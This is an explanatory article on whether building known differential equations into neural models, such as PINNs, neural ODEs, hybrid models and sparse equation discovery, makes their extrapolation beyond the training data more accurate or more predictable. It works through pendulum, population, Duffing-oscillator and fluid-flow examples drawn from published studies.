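# Known differential equations inside learned models, and how far they make extrapolation reliable

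## What does it mean to build a differential equation into a learned model, and what counts as extrapolation?

Scientists and engineers have long predicted how a system will change either by writing down a law of its motion and computing what follows, or by fitting a flexible model to measurements. Some models combine the two approaches. *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting* (Yin, Le Guen and colleagues, 2020) traces the first combinations to the 1990s, when researchers used neural networks to supply unknown parameters of physical models. The practice is now called scientific machine learning.

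Building a differential equation into a learned model is attractive in large part because it might help predict conditions that nobody has measured. Haywood-Alexander, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Discussing the Spectrum of Physics-Enhanced Machine Learning*, survey such methods for structures like bridges and wind turbines, where engineers cannot practically collect data for every combination of weather and load. A model fitted only to the data they have may predict the other combinations poorly.

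### A pendulum, an equation and a network

A pendulum with friction is enough to show the parts. Its state, meaning the numbers that fix what happens next, consists of the angle it makes with the downward vertical and the speed at which that angle changes. A differential equation is a rule that gives a system's rate of change from its present state. For the damped pendulum the rule is

angular acceleration = −w² × sin(angle) − a × (angular speed).

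The numbers w and a are parameters, which stay fixed while one pendulum swings but differ between pendulums. The parameter w sets the frequency (a small frictionless swing takes 2π/w seconds there and back), and a sets the strength of the friction. If θ is the angle and v is the angular speed, the same rule is dθ/dt = v and dv/dt = −w² sin θ − a v.

Solving the equation means following the rule forward in small steps. If w = 2 and a = 0.2, a pendulum released from rest at half a radian (about 29 degrees) has an initial acceleration of −4 × 0.479, or about −1.92 radians per second squared. After a hundredth of a second, its velocity is therefore about −0.019 radians per second. Because the pendulum has moved and friction now acts on it, the rule gives a slightly different acceleration for the next step. A computer repeats this thousands of times, with more careful arithmetic, to compute the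 pendulum's path.

A neural network starts from no such rule. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds further adjustable numbers, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. With enough of these units, the network can approximate almost any smooth relation between input and output. To fit it, the computer repeatedly changes all the adjustable numbers slightly in the direction that lowers an error, usually the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the measurements. Nothing in this procedure is specific to pendulums. The network also has many more adjustable numbers than the pendulum's equation, which has two parameters. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto (2026), in *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling*, tested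 a conventional network with 1,362 adjustable numbers on an oscillator that, like the pendulum, has two state variables.

### From no built-in structure to a full simulator

Several designs fall between the network alone and the equation alone. Each can be written in one line, where x is the state (θ and v together) and NN is a neural network.

- A black-box network maps past states to the next one: x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t), x(t − Δt), …).
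- A neural ODE (the letters stand for ordinary differential equation) uses the network for the rate of change and lets a numerical solver turn rates into a path: dx/dt = NN(x).
- A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, takes the time and returns the angle at that time, θ(t) = NN(t), and its training adds a penalty for breaking the equation: loss = data error + average of (θ″ + w² sin θ + a θ′)², where the primes stand for rates of change.
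- A network restricted to a class of mechanics learns one energy function H and derives all motion from it, with p for momentum: dθ/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂θ, H = NN(θ, p).
- A hybrid model keeps the part of the equation that the modeller trusts and adds a learned correction term: dv/dt = −w² sin θ + NN(θ, v).
- An equation chosen from a fixed list of terms gets its coefficients from the data, most of them zero: dv/dt = c₁θ + c₂v + c₃ sin θ + c₄ cos θ + ….
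- A full simulator has the whole equation and leaves only the parameters to fit: dv/dt = −w² sin θ − a v, with w and a unknown.

*Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced the neural ODE. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) derives it from an older kind of network, in which each layer adds a correction to the state it receives. Making these corrections instantaneous turns the stack of layers into a rate of change. A neural ODE therefore has the form of a differential equation but contains no physics of the pendulum.

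Haywood-Alexander and colleagues distinguish how much physics the modeller prescribes from how strictly the model must obey it. Ranking the designs on a single scale from black box to white box mixes up these two properties. A PINN of the kind above has the entire equation in its loss, which *Physics-Modeled Neural Networks* (2026) writes as a data term plus a physics term. The physics term only penalises violations, so the trained network may still break the equation. The energy-based network contains much less physics but always obeys what it contains. This can also be a limitation, because motion derived from a fixed H conserves energy, so the network cannot describe a damped pendulum until someone adds a friction term.

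In the pendulum example of Yin and colleagues, the known part of the hybrid is the frictionless equation, and the network has to learn the friction. But many splits between the two parts reproduce the data equally well, so a flexible network could model the whole motion and leave w without meaning. Yin and colleagues therefore look for the smallest correction term that still fits. Schmid, Fernandes del Pozo and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Uncertainty Quantification in Universal Differential Equations*, distinguish a network added to the known terms from one that replaces a quantity inside them, which for a pendulum might be a friction coefficient that drifts as the bearing warms up. The term "universal differential equation" comes from *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning* (2020), which applies it to any differential equation that a flexible learned function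 defines "in full or part". Under that definition, a neural ODE is the extreme case in which the learned function defines the whole equation.

The best-known method for choosing an equation's terms from a list is SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), and its success depends heavily on whether the list contains the right terms. In *OrthoReg*, Richter and Kilbertus (2026) simulated a pendulum with three extra forces that their list could not express, and added a network to model the remainder. Their model is therefore a hybrid in which both the mechanistic part and the network are learned from data.

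### Ways of leaving the training range

Machine-learning papers often define extrapolation as predicting for a point outside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the region inside a skin stretched tightly around them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) and *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021) both use this definition. According to the second paper, when each example consists of many numbers, a new one almost never falls inside the hull, even if it comes from the same source as the others. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (2022) notes that a point outside the hull need not be unusual in any other way. For a physical system, it is more useful to specify how the new conditions differ from those in the training data.

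| Respect | Pendulum in training | Pendulum in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Later times | First 10 seconds after release | The following minute |
| New starting states | Released from rest | Pushed from the hanging position |
| New parameter values | Rods of half a metre to a metre | A two-metre rod, hence a smaller w |
| New outside forcing | Swinging freely | Pushed rhythmically at the pivot |
| Different regime of motion | Swinging back and forth | Going over the top and settling a full turn away |
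| Larger magnitudes | Swings of up to 10 degrees | Swings of up to 60 degrees |

The rows overlap in practice. Mouli, Alam and Ribeiro (2023), in *MetaPhysiCa*, trained models on simulated pendulums dropped from less than 90 degrees and tested them on pendulums dropped from almost upright, which changes both the starting state and the magnitude. In a harder version, they also changed the parameters.

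Magnitude has its own row because a wrong formula can be nearly correct when values are small. At 10 degrees, sin θ and θ (in radians) differ by half a per cent, so small swings give almost no evidence for one over the other. At 60 degrees, θ is about a fifth larger than sin θ.

"Regime" is the hardest of the six to define. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) use the standard test from dynamical systems theory, which counts two systems as equivalent if a continuous, reversible deformation of the state space carries the paths of one onto the paths of the other and keeps their direction. A regime is new if it is not equivalent to anything in the training data. For example, if a motor on the pivot adds a constant angular acceleration, the pendulum can rest at some angle as long as that acceleration stays below w².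 Above w², it has no resting angle and turns forever. A tiny increase in the motor's strength across this threshold therefore removes the resting point, and a model can be very accurate below the threshold without reproducing this change. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) makes the general point that low error on individual steps does not guarantee the right behaviour in a new regime.

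Whether a test lies outside the training range can depend on the model's design. A PINN takes time as its input, so if it was trained on the first ten seconds of a pendulum's motion, the eleventh second is outside its training range. A neural ODE takes the state as its input, and in the eleventh second the pendulum may well pass through angles and speeds close to those already in the data. For PINNs, there are two ranges to consider. Haywood-Alexander and colleagues separate the period that has measurements from the period over which the modeller imposes the equation, for instance the first 40 seconds and the full 120. A prediction for second 100 is then outside the measured period but inside the one where the equation is imposed, and a prediction for second 130 is outside both.

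A model may pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms*, Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) compared well-known methods on the Lorenz equations, a system of three equations with chaotic solutions. They refitted each method for each task and scored it on hidden data, with 100 for a perfect forecast. No method scored high on every task. SINDy scored about 82 on a short forecast past the end of the training run and 15 on a parameter value beyond those in training, while the neural ODE scored 43 and 88 on the same two tasks.

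The same thing happens with starting states. Mouli and colleagues tested CoDA, a method that adapts to systems with new parameters. On simulated epidemics, its typical error was 0.4 per cent of the natural spread of the data when the starting populations resembled those in training. With ten times as many susceptible people at the start, the error exceeded the spread. Distance alone does not explain such failures. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto fitted their 1,362-parameter neural ODE to a single run of an oscillator, with errors of 7 and 8 per cent on the two state variables. When they started the oscillator nearer to rest, the errors rose to about 12 and 14 per cent, and the predicted oscillations were too fast.

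Richter and Kilbertus also found that the benefit of a hybrid depended on the type of extrapolation. Their method stops the network from duplicating terms on the list. Compared with a more standard hybrid, it cut the error on their altered pendulum nearly fortyfold at later times and by a factor of several hundred for new parameters. It made hardly any difference for new starting states, where the error with either hybrid was about as large as the motion itself. Some of this contrast may come from the scoring, because the first two figures measure errors in the rate of change, while the third measures errors in the path, where small mistakes accumulate.

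### Two senses of "more reliable"

"More reliable" can mean that the error outside the training range is smaller, or that its size and direction can be foreseen. A model can be more reliable in one sense and less reliable in the other. Suppose a simulator leaves out friction. With a = 0.2, the real pendulum's swings shrink to about 37 per cent of their initial width in ten seconds, while the simulated swings do not shrink at all. The forecast is bad, but anyone who knows that friction is missing knows that the simulated swings will be too wide, and can use a rough value for a to work out by how much. A black-box network might be much closer on average, but its forecasts could be too high on one occasion and too low on the next, with no warning of which. An engineer who has to leave room for the swing may therefore prefer the simulator.

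Writers on AI systems have drawn the same distinction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems with the same average performance, 62.5 per cent. One does badly on winding roads and another in fog, so passengers can tell beforehand which trips to refuse. Two others have no simple pattern to their failures. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) follow aviation and nuclear engineering in preferring predictable failures to rarer, unpredictable ones.

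Foresight can take several forms. One may know the sign of an error because one knows what the equation omits. One may have a formula for how far a forecast can stretch, such as the bound that Trede and colleagues derive for the range of reliable extrapolation. Or the forecast may come with probabilities, and it is calibrated if events given a chance of 80 per cent happen 80 per cent of the time. A standard identity, which Schmid and colleagues apply to hybrid models, shows what such probabilities have to cover:

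expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Noise is randomness in the measurements. Variance is the scatter between models fitted to different samples of data, and bias is the error that would remain after averaging all those models. Refitting a model many times estimates the variance but not the bias, which can be large if the equation is wrong.

We can compare two models fitted to the same measurements, one with the equation and one without, on test conditions that lie outside the training range in a specified respect. The equation makes extrapolation more reliable in the first sense if the model that includes it has the smaller average error on those tests. It does so in the second sense if a person who has only the training data and the equation can set limits on that model's error, and preferably predict its sign, the tests confirm these predictions, and the limits are tighter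 than any that would hold for the other model. Both senses need to be checked separately for a correct equation and for a misspecified one, meaning one whose form is wrong, so that no choice of parameters makes it true. The frictionless equation is misspecified for every real pendulum, since no value of w makes the swinging stop.

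## Why do unconstrained networks go wrong outside their data, and what can the right structure guarantee?

Suppose a population x follows dx/dt = x(1 − x/100). It grows almost exponentially while small and levels off at 100, the most its surroundings can support. It starts at 1, and an ecologist counts it until it reaches 10, at t = 2.40. The exact solution, x(t) = 100/(1 + 99e^(−t)), gives 97 at t = 8. How close to 97 can a model get using only the early counts?

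If the ecologist has the right form of the law, dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K), and lacks only the constants r and K, the forecast can be exact. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate per head, r − (r/K)x, which is a straight line in x. The counts give a rate of 0.99 when x = 1 and 0.90 when x = 10. The line through these points reaches zero at x = 100, so the ecologist finds the ceiling without having seen the population near it. This requires clean data, because if the second rate is measured as 0.91 or 0.89, the estimated ceiling is about 112 or 90. It also requires the right form, since a wrong law can fit the same counts and give a very different forecast.

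A neural network that takes the time and returns the population can fit the counts as closely as anyone likes, but there are no counts after t = 2.40. If it continues from there in a straight line at the same slope, 9 per unit of time, it gives about 60 at t = 8. The line crosses the true curve at about t = 12.4 and keeps rising, so the forecast is too low before then and too high afterwards. A neural ODE instead learns the growth rate as a function of the population, and continuing that function in a straight line gives a much larger error. At x = 10 the rate is 9 and rises by 0.8 for each extra unit of population. If it keeps rising like that, the predicted population at t = 8 is about 990.

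### How networks continue beyond their data

Networks built from ReLU units eventually continue in a straight line. A ReLU unit returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight pieces joined at a kink. The graph of a network with finitely many of these units is also made of straight pieces, and beyond the last kink it is a single straight line. With several inputs, the same holds along any straight line leading away from the origin. This is true however the network is trained, but it doesn't determine where the last kink lies or what slope the final piece has. The figure of 60 follows if the slope at the edge of the data persists.

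A sharper result holds under narrow conditions for networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. The network must have two layers and be so wide that its weights barely move during training, and the error must be the squared difference. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the trained network then approaches a constant, with a deviation that shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. Such a network can extrapolate a linear relation correctly if its training examples cover enough directions, but it cannot follow a parabola or a sine wave far outside its data. A designer can get around this limit by computing the nonlinear terms beforehand and supplying them as inputs. For instance, the growth rate of the population is a linear function of x and x², so a network that receives both has only a linear relation to learn.

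Networks with other units extrapolate differently. The graphs of tanh and sigmoid units flatten at both ends. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that a network of such units with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training interval. A population forecast from such a network would level off, as the real population does, but nothing in the early counts would make the forecast level off at 100.

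### Systems that can settle in more than one place

In these examples the network gets the size of something wrong. It can also miss a whole kind of behaviour, and Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, give a theory of when that happens. An attractor is a state, or a set of states, into which a system settles. The starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. Their main example is the Duffing oscillator without outside forcing:

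dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10.

A ball rolling with friction on a track with two hollows and a hump between them comes to rest at x = −3.16 or x = +3.16, depending on where it starts and how fast. Suppose a researcher has recorded only runs that end in the left hollow. These data come from one basin, but the researcher wants a model that is also right about the other. Researchers had seldom tried this. When Göring and colleagues surveyed the test systems in 59 papers, they counted only three with several attractors.

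Göring and colleagues judge a model by two errors rather than by comparing predicted and true paths point by point, because in a chaotic system even a nearly perfect model soon drifts away from the true path. The statistical error compares how much time the true and predicted paths spend in each part of the state space. The topological error is the share of starting states from which the model ends up in the wrong place or in the wrong kind of motion. If a model lacks an attractor, both errors are proportional to the size of that attractor's basin.

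They then define when the whole system can be learned from part of it. Given a class of models and some data from the training basins, the problem is strictly learnable if every model in the class that has zero error on those basins also has zero error on the other basins. The definition is demanding, since a single model that fits the training basins perfectly but fails elsewhere violates it. If the definition is met, it does not matter which of the perfectly fitting models training finds.

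### One run can be enough

Suppose the modeller supplies a list of terms, as SINDy requires, and the true law is a sum of some of these terms with unknown coefficients. Theorem 4.1 of Göring and colleagues then gives strict learnability from a single run in one basin, on one condition. The heart of the proof is short. Let c and c′ be two sets of coefficients that both reproduce the rates of change along the whole run. Subtracting one law from the other gives

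(c₁ − c₁′)ψ₁(x) + (c₂ − c₂′)ψ₂(x) + … + (cₘ − cₘ′)ψₘ(x) = 0

for every state x on the run, where the ψ are the terms on the list. Either the two sets are identical, then, or the run satisfies an equation made up of the listed terms. The condition of the theorem is that it satisfies no such equation. In that case only one set of coefficients fits, and because the same coefficients govern every basin, the model is right everywhere. The ecologist's calculation works for the same reason: between x = 1 and x = 10, no fixed combination of x and x² is always zero.

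The condition can fail on a circular path. On the circle x² + y² = 1, the expression x² + y² − 1 is always zero, so a modeller whose list contains 1, x² and y² can add any multiple of it to the law without changing the fit. Göring and colleagues tested this on a system with two closed cycles, giving SINDy a list of polynomials up to the sixth degree. SINDy recovered the law from a run that ended on the inner cycle, which satisfies no such equation, but found a wrong law from the outer cycle, which is a circle.

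The modeller can check the condition before making any forecast, by evaluating every term at every data point and testing whether some fixed combination always vanishes. If one does, a run from elsewhere may help, or a shorter list. A longer list makes matters worse. The predator–prey equations of Lotka and Volterra show why:

dx/dt = αx − βxy, dy/dt = δxy − γy.

Solutions of the Lotka–Volterra equations keep δx − γ ln x + βy − α ln y constant. This does no harm if the list of candidate terms contains only polynomials. But if a modeller adds logarithms as a precaution, setting this quantity equal to its constant value gives an equation of the kind the theorem excludes, and one run no longer determines the law.

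The same equations show how much the right form can help. In *MPINeuralODE*, Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues (2026) fitted one model that had the exact form and four unknown constants, and four neural ODEs with about 67,000 parameters each. They ran all five from starting populations that were not in the training data. The mean squared error was about 0.000003 for the exact form and between 15.6 and 20.5 for the networks, even though two of the networks were penalized in training for departing from the true equation. A mean squared error of 16 means a typical error of about 4, in a system where the average populations are 3 and 1.5. The comparison favors the exact form, because Yang and colleagues fitted its constants directly to the true rates of change, without noise. They present its result as an upper bound on what knowing the law can achieve.

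### Why more data from the same basin does not help

Most networks are not restricted to a list of terms, and large enough ones can approximate almost any smooth rule. Theorem 4.2 of Göring and colleagues shows that the problem, unlike the case with a list of terms, is not strictly learnable for the class of all smooth rules. Infinitely many models have zero error on the training basin and a substantial error elsewhere.

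The proof constructs them. Let f be the true rule. Choose a small patch of the state space inside the unseen basin, away from its attractor, and a smooth function B that equals 1 in the middle of the patch and 0 everywhere outside it. Choose also a rule s that pulls every nearby state towards some point in the patch. The altered rule

g(x) = f(x) + B(x)·(s(x) − f(x))

is identical to f on the whole training basin. In the unseen basin it has a resting place that the real system lacks, and since that place can lie anywhere in the patch, there are infinitely many such rules. The theorem has one technical condition, which excludes systems whose paths lead from any region of the unseen part to any other.

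Since f and g agree at every state in this basin, even a million exact measurements from it could not distinguish them. Göring and colleagues saw the same problem in practice when they trained a recurrent network on the Duffing oscillator. The network's error over the whole state space stayed high as they added more and more data from one basin, but fell quickly when the added data came from both.

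### The Duffing experiments

In their main experiment, Göring and colleagues trained three kinds of black-box model, 50 times each, on four runs from one basin of the oscillator. They used a neural ODE, a recurrent network (which carries a hidden state from one time step to the next) and a reservoir computer. A reservoir computer is a large recurrent network with fixed random connections, in which training adjusts only the output weights. They tested all the models from a grid of starting states that covered both basins. All three kinds reproduced the training runs well but failed to generalise to the unseen attractor.

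The same three designs learned both basins accurately when the training data included runs from both, so lack of capacity does not explain the failure. The recurrent network had 1,116 parameters and the neural ODE had 1,842, which is plenty for two resting points.

SINDy, given the same kind of data, found the second hollow as long as its list contained the cubic term. When Göring and colleagues removed that term, the strict guarantee of Theorem 4.1 no longer held, and the law SINDy inferred was at best correct near the data. A force made up of a constant, a multiple of x and a multiple of x² is zero in at most two places, and only one of them can be a stable resting point, so no choice of coefficients gives two hollows. Close to the left hollow, however, the true force is nearly −2(x + 3.16), which the remaining terms can express, so runs that stay near it give little sign that anything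 is missing.

Göring and colleagues investigated why training picks a failing model when good ones are available. They started with 20 recurrent networks that already modelled both basins correctly and continued training them on data from only one. The error on that basin hardly changed, while the error on the other rose about twentyfold. They explain this by the number of directions in which the weights can change without affecting the training error. At the good solution, there were on average about 182 such directions with data from both basins and about 311 with data from one. Training could therefore drift along the additional directions without raising the training error, and the networks lost the second attractor as a result. The usual starting point does not help either, because every network they created with the customary small random weights had a single resting point before training.

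### Can less than the whole law be enough?

A model can also build in some structure without a complete list of terms. Trede and colleagues, from the same research group, studied extrapolation to new parameter values. They trained one model on many versions of a system, using a hidden number to represent the parameter that varied. In the usual design, this number influences all the network's weights, whereas a parameter in most textbook equations affects only one or two terms. The training data leave many of the extra influences undetermined, and their effect grows in proportion to the distance from the training range.

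The remedy was to penalise such influences, so that the hidden number acts on only a few weights. Trede and colleagues tested this on the Lorenz equations, training neural ODEs only at parameter values where the system settles at one of two points. Inside the training range, models with and without the penalty did about equally well. The models without it failed at the onset of chaos, near a parameter value of 24.7, while those with it followed the true behaviour far beyond that point. The models were not given the Lorenz equations, but the method assumes that the parameter appears in few terms and that it enters as a simple multiplier, f₀(x) + p·f₁(x).

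One bound on the range of reliable extrapolation applies to models that advance in fixed time steps. These models treat the parameter's effect over a whole step as linear, although the true effect is nonlinear. The fitted weights can be used to calculate where the gap between the two exceeds a chosen tolerance. The bound covers only this source of error, and it holds only if the model has the linear part right.

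Dakhmouche and Gorji propose a more general explanation for the gap between networks and physical laws, which they call structural variability. A network repeats one kind of building block many times, whereas an equation such as Navier–Stokes, the standard law of fluid motion, produces both smooth and turbulent flow. They measure the variety of a model's building blocks by the differential equations the blocks satisfy. An exponential satisfies a first-order equation and a sine wave a second-order one, so they count as different. Sine and cosine count as the same because they satisfy the same equation. Their first proposition is that if the blocks lack variety, there is always a smooth function that fits the data closely but lies arbitrarily far from everything the model can produce.

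The proof covers a much narrower class of models than neural networks. It requires that one fixed linear differential equation holds for every block at every setting of the parameters, as it would for a sum of sine waves with given frequencies. The equation that a tanh network satisfies changes with its weights, so the proof does not apply to it. The conclusion also does not distinguish models that extrapolate poorly from those that extrapolate well. It holds for the ecologist's law too, because a curve that passes through all the counts and then swings wildly up and down is far from every solution of that law. This does not hurt the ecologist's predictions, because the population does not behave like that.

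In small experiments, Dakhmouche and Gorji replaced a standard network of sigmoid units with a sum of subnetworks with different numbers of layers, which gives the parts equations of different order. Outside the training range, the mean squared error fell from 1.17 to 0.08 on a sine wave, but rose from 0.002 to 0.008 on a tanh curve, which sigmoid units already suit. On electricity data, the gain was 23 per cent for the shortest forecast window and 1 per cent for the longest. By their own result on flattening, a sum of sigmoid networks still approaches a constant, so its better fit to the sine wave must eventually fail. Variety in the building blocks may extend the useful range, but these experiments are only weak evidence that it explains the success of physical laws.

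### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 4.1 assumes that the list contains every term of the true law and that the data are exact. With noisy data, a combination of terms that nearly vanishes along the run is almost as harmful as one that vanishes completely, as the ecologist's uncertain ceiling shows. Göring and colleagues expect that for systems like the climate or the brain, a list of polynomials will usually be only a convenient simplification.

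Theorem 4.2 proves that bad models exist, but not that training will produce them. The good model also fits the data, and training may happen to produce that one instead. In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) trained a reservoir computer with 75 units on ten runs from one basin of the same Duffing oscillator, and started each forecast with ten observations of the new run. The model located the unseen resting point. It also assigned most starting states to the correct basin, with errors mainly along the boundary, even when it received the position but not the speed.

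The result depended on where the training runs began. With starting positions and speeds between −10 and 10, the model did about as well as one trained on both basins. With a range of −4 to 4, it missed the second hollow and predicted a resting point near x = 1.1, where the real system has none. This is probably because a ball with enough energy rolls through both hollows several times before it settles in one, so runs from a wide range of starts pass all around the unseen resting point even though none ends there. Göring and colleagues' runs may have covered less of the state space, but the two set-ups also differ in the number of runs, the length of the opening observations and how the output weights were fitted, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

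Norton and colleagues repeated the test with a pendulum that swings over three magnets and comes to rest above one of them. They trained a reservoir computer with 2,500 units on 100 runs that all ended at the same magnet. It picked the right magnet in about 67 per cent of new runs, compared with 47 per cent for choosing the magnet nearest the pendulum when the forecast began. They suggest that their fitting method, which penalises large weights, may lead to simple rules that happen to remain true elsewhere, but they have not proved this. A modeller with a list of terms can check whether any combination of them vanishes on the training run before trusting the model in another basin, but nobody has yet worked out a comparable test for the reservoir computer.

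## Does penalising violations of the equation help beyond the training region?

A physics-informed neural network uses the equation only during training, whereas a model built from a list of terms still contains it when making a forecast. The network's forecasts come from its weights alone, so the equation can help only through the penalty's effect on those weights.

### How the penalty works

Take again the damped pendulum's PINN, NN(t), and suppose the measurements are angles θⱼ at times tⱼ. The modeller also picks a second set of times sᵢ, known as collocation points, at which nobody needs to have measured anything. Training then minimises

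loss = average of (NN(tⱼ) − θⱼ)² + λ × average of (NN″(sᵢ) + w² sin NN(sᵢ) + a NN′(sᵢ))².

The expression in the last pair of brackets is the residual, which measures how far the network's curve is from satisfying the equation at sᵢ. The number λ sets the weight of the equation relative to the data.

The derivatives NN′ and NN″ come from automatic differentiation, which splits the network into elementary operations with known derivatives and combines those derivatives by the chain rule. For a network with a single unit, NN(t) = c tanh(kt), this gives NN′(t) = ck(1 − tanh²(kt)), and a second pass gives NN″. Chuang and Barba (2023), in *Predictive Limitations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Vortex Shedding*, point out that these are the exact derivatives of the network, not of the true solution.

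The penalty applies only at the chosen times. Suppose these all lie in the first ten seconds, and the network reproduces the pendulum's motion perfectly there. Adding (t − 10)³ to the curve after t = 10 keeps it smooth, because the added term and its first two derivatives are zero at t = 10. The angle is then wrong by one radian at t = 11 and by eight at t = 12, but the loss is still zero, so it does not favour the true curve over this one. A large enough network can approximate the altered curve as closely as desired. A structure imposed exactly, instead of by a penalty, would hold at every time.

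*A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) describes a PINN trained on a damped spring that swings about three times a second. The training data and collocation points came from the first second. The network's error was 1.13 per cent there and 2,007 per cent in the next second. The second figure is so large partly because the error is relative to the true motion, which has almost died out by then. But the network had also stopped oscillating and drifted towards a constant displacement of −1.19. With a spring constant of 400 and a mass of 1, the equation gives an acceleration of 476 units for a mass at rest at that displacement, so a forecast that stays there clearly violates it.

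### Missing data and missing equation points

If a PINN has collocation points beyond the measured period, the equation and the starting angle and speed determine the motion there, and training amounts to solving the equation by fitting a curve. Without them, the prediction depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

Collocation points need no measurements, so a modeller who knows the equation can add them wherever a forecast is wanted. But a modeller who knows the whole equation and the starting state can also use an ordinary numerical solver. In *Can Physics-Informed Neural Networks beat the Finite Element Method?* (2023), Grossmann, Komorowska and colleagues compared PINNs with a standard solver on several equations, and the PINNs did not outperform the solver on solution time and accuracy. In a chapter of *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024), McGreivy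 and Hakim reviewed 76 articles claiming that machine learning beat standard solvers on fluid equations, and found that 60 had compared against a weak baseline.

A PINN is more useful when an input that a solver needs, such as a parameter or part of the starting state, is unknown and has to be estimated from scattered measurements. Even then, the modeller can compute the forecast with a solver, using the parameters and state that the PINN estimated.

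### Training can fail even where the equation applies

Adding collocation points does not guarantee the right solution. Howard, Murphy and colleagues (2023), in *Stacked networks improve physics-informed training*, trained ten PINNs on a one-metre pendulum with weak friction. They imposed the equation over the full 20 seconds and gave the networks only the starting angle and speed. All ten predicted that the pendulum would come to rest after about 14 seconds, when its swings should still have been about 70 per cent as wide as at the start.

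A pendulum hanging motionless satisfies the equation exactly, so a network that follows the true motion for a while and then bends towards rest violates the equation only during the bend. The penalty is averaged over all collocation points, which dilutes this violation. Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems* that such resting states create local minima of the loss, where training can get stuck. They trained 100 networks per setting on a frictionless pendulum and counted a run as successful if its error was below 15 per cent. For a release at 100 degrees, a small tanh network succeeded in all 100 runs over 2.5 seconds, 90 over 5 seconds and none over 7.5 seconds. A larger network succeeded in 84 runs over 7.5 seconds. For a release at 175 degrees, however, the larger network succeeded only once over 7.5 seconds, and in 70 runs the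 predicted pendulum ended up balanced upside down.

In *Stabilizing PINNs*, Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025) added a penalty for predicting that a system stays at an unstable equilibrium, where the slightest push would move it away. On the Duffing oscillator, the success rate rose from 30 to 70 per cent across 20 random starting states near such a point. The penalty is zero at a stable equilibrium, so it would not directly discourage the false prediction of rest in Howard and colleagues' pendulum.

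The same problem affects fluids. Above a certain speed, the flow past a cylinder sheds vortices from alternate sides, although a steady flow also satisfies the equations. Chuang and Barba gave a PINN 16 snapshots from a conventional simulation, covering times 125 to 140, and penalised violations of the equations from 125 to 200. By time 144 the predicted flow had stopped shedding vortices, and then it drifted towards the steady state. Training took 33.5 hours. The conventional simulation, which covered the whole period from 0 to 200, took 1.7 hours on a graphics processor five generations older.

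Better training methods can help with this flow. Shah (2026), in *Complementary, Not Cumulative*, replaced the tanh units with sine waves and added causal weighting, which gives the equation at later times little weight until the network satisfies it at earlier ones. The combination reduced the average error to 4.1 per cent, whereas nearly every technique Shah tried alone did no better than the baseline. But Shah also gave the network 40,000 values from a simulation of the same eight seconds, so the result is about filling in a known period, not forecasting the next one.

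### How far past the last equation point?

Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, were the first to study closely how PINNs behave beyond their collocation points. They used four equations for quantities that vary along a line and in time: a diffusion equation, a diffusion–reaction equation, Burgers' equation (a simple model of a steepening wave) and the Allen–Cahn equation (a model of separating phases). They imposed each equation from t = 0 to 0.5 and tested the network up to t = 1.

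All four networks had almost no error inside the training period. Beyond it, the two diffusion networks were nearly as accurate, but the other two had large errors. Once the training error was near zero, adding layers, units, collocation points or training time made no difference to the error outside the training period. This fits the example with (t − 10)³, since more points inside the training period do not constrain the solution beyond it.

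Fesser and colleagues use Fourier spectra to explain the contrast between the equations. The solution at any moment can be written as a sum of sine waves of different wavelengths, and the spectrum lists the strength of each wave. In both diffusion problems all the waves shrink by the same factor, so their relative strengths never change. In the Burgers and Allen–Cahn problems the relative strengths shift over time, and the networks did not predict the shift. PINNs also extrapolated well on solutions built from as many as 20 sine waves that all decayed together, so short waves alone did not cause the poor extrapolation. Networks designed to represent short waves did no better on Burgers' equation than ordinary ones.

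The favourable cases were also very easy. Fesser and colleagues chose the source terms in the diffusion problems so that each exact solution is a fixed shape multiplied by e^(−t). The network therefore only has to extrapolate a smooth decay in that factor, from 0.61 at t = 0.5 to 0.37 at t = 1. Even a straight line with the correct slope at t = 0.5 would reach 0.30, an error of 18 per cent. The PINNs did much better, but their error grew exponentially with time for all four equations. In a cosmological example, the network in *SPINN* (2025) learned to simulate a form of dark matter up to about t = 3. It stayed close to the numerical solution until about t = 4, then began to deviate. A PINN may therefore remain usable for a short time past its last collocation point, particularly if the solution keeps its shape. A modeller can check for a shifting spectrum within the training period, but that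 check would miss a shift that begins later.

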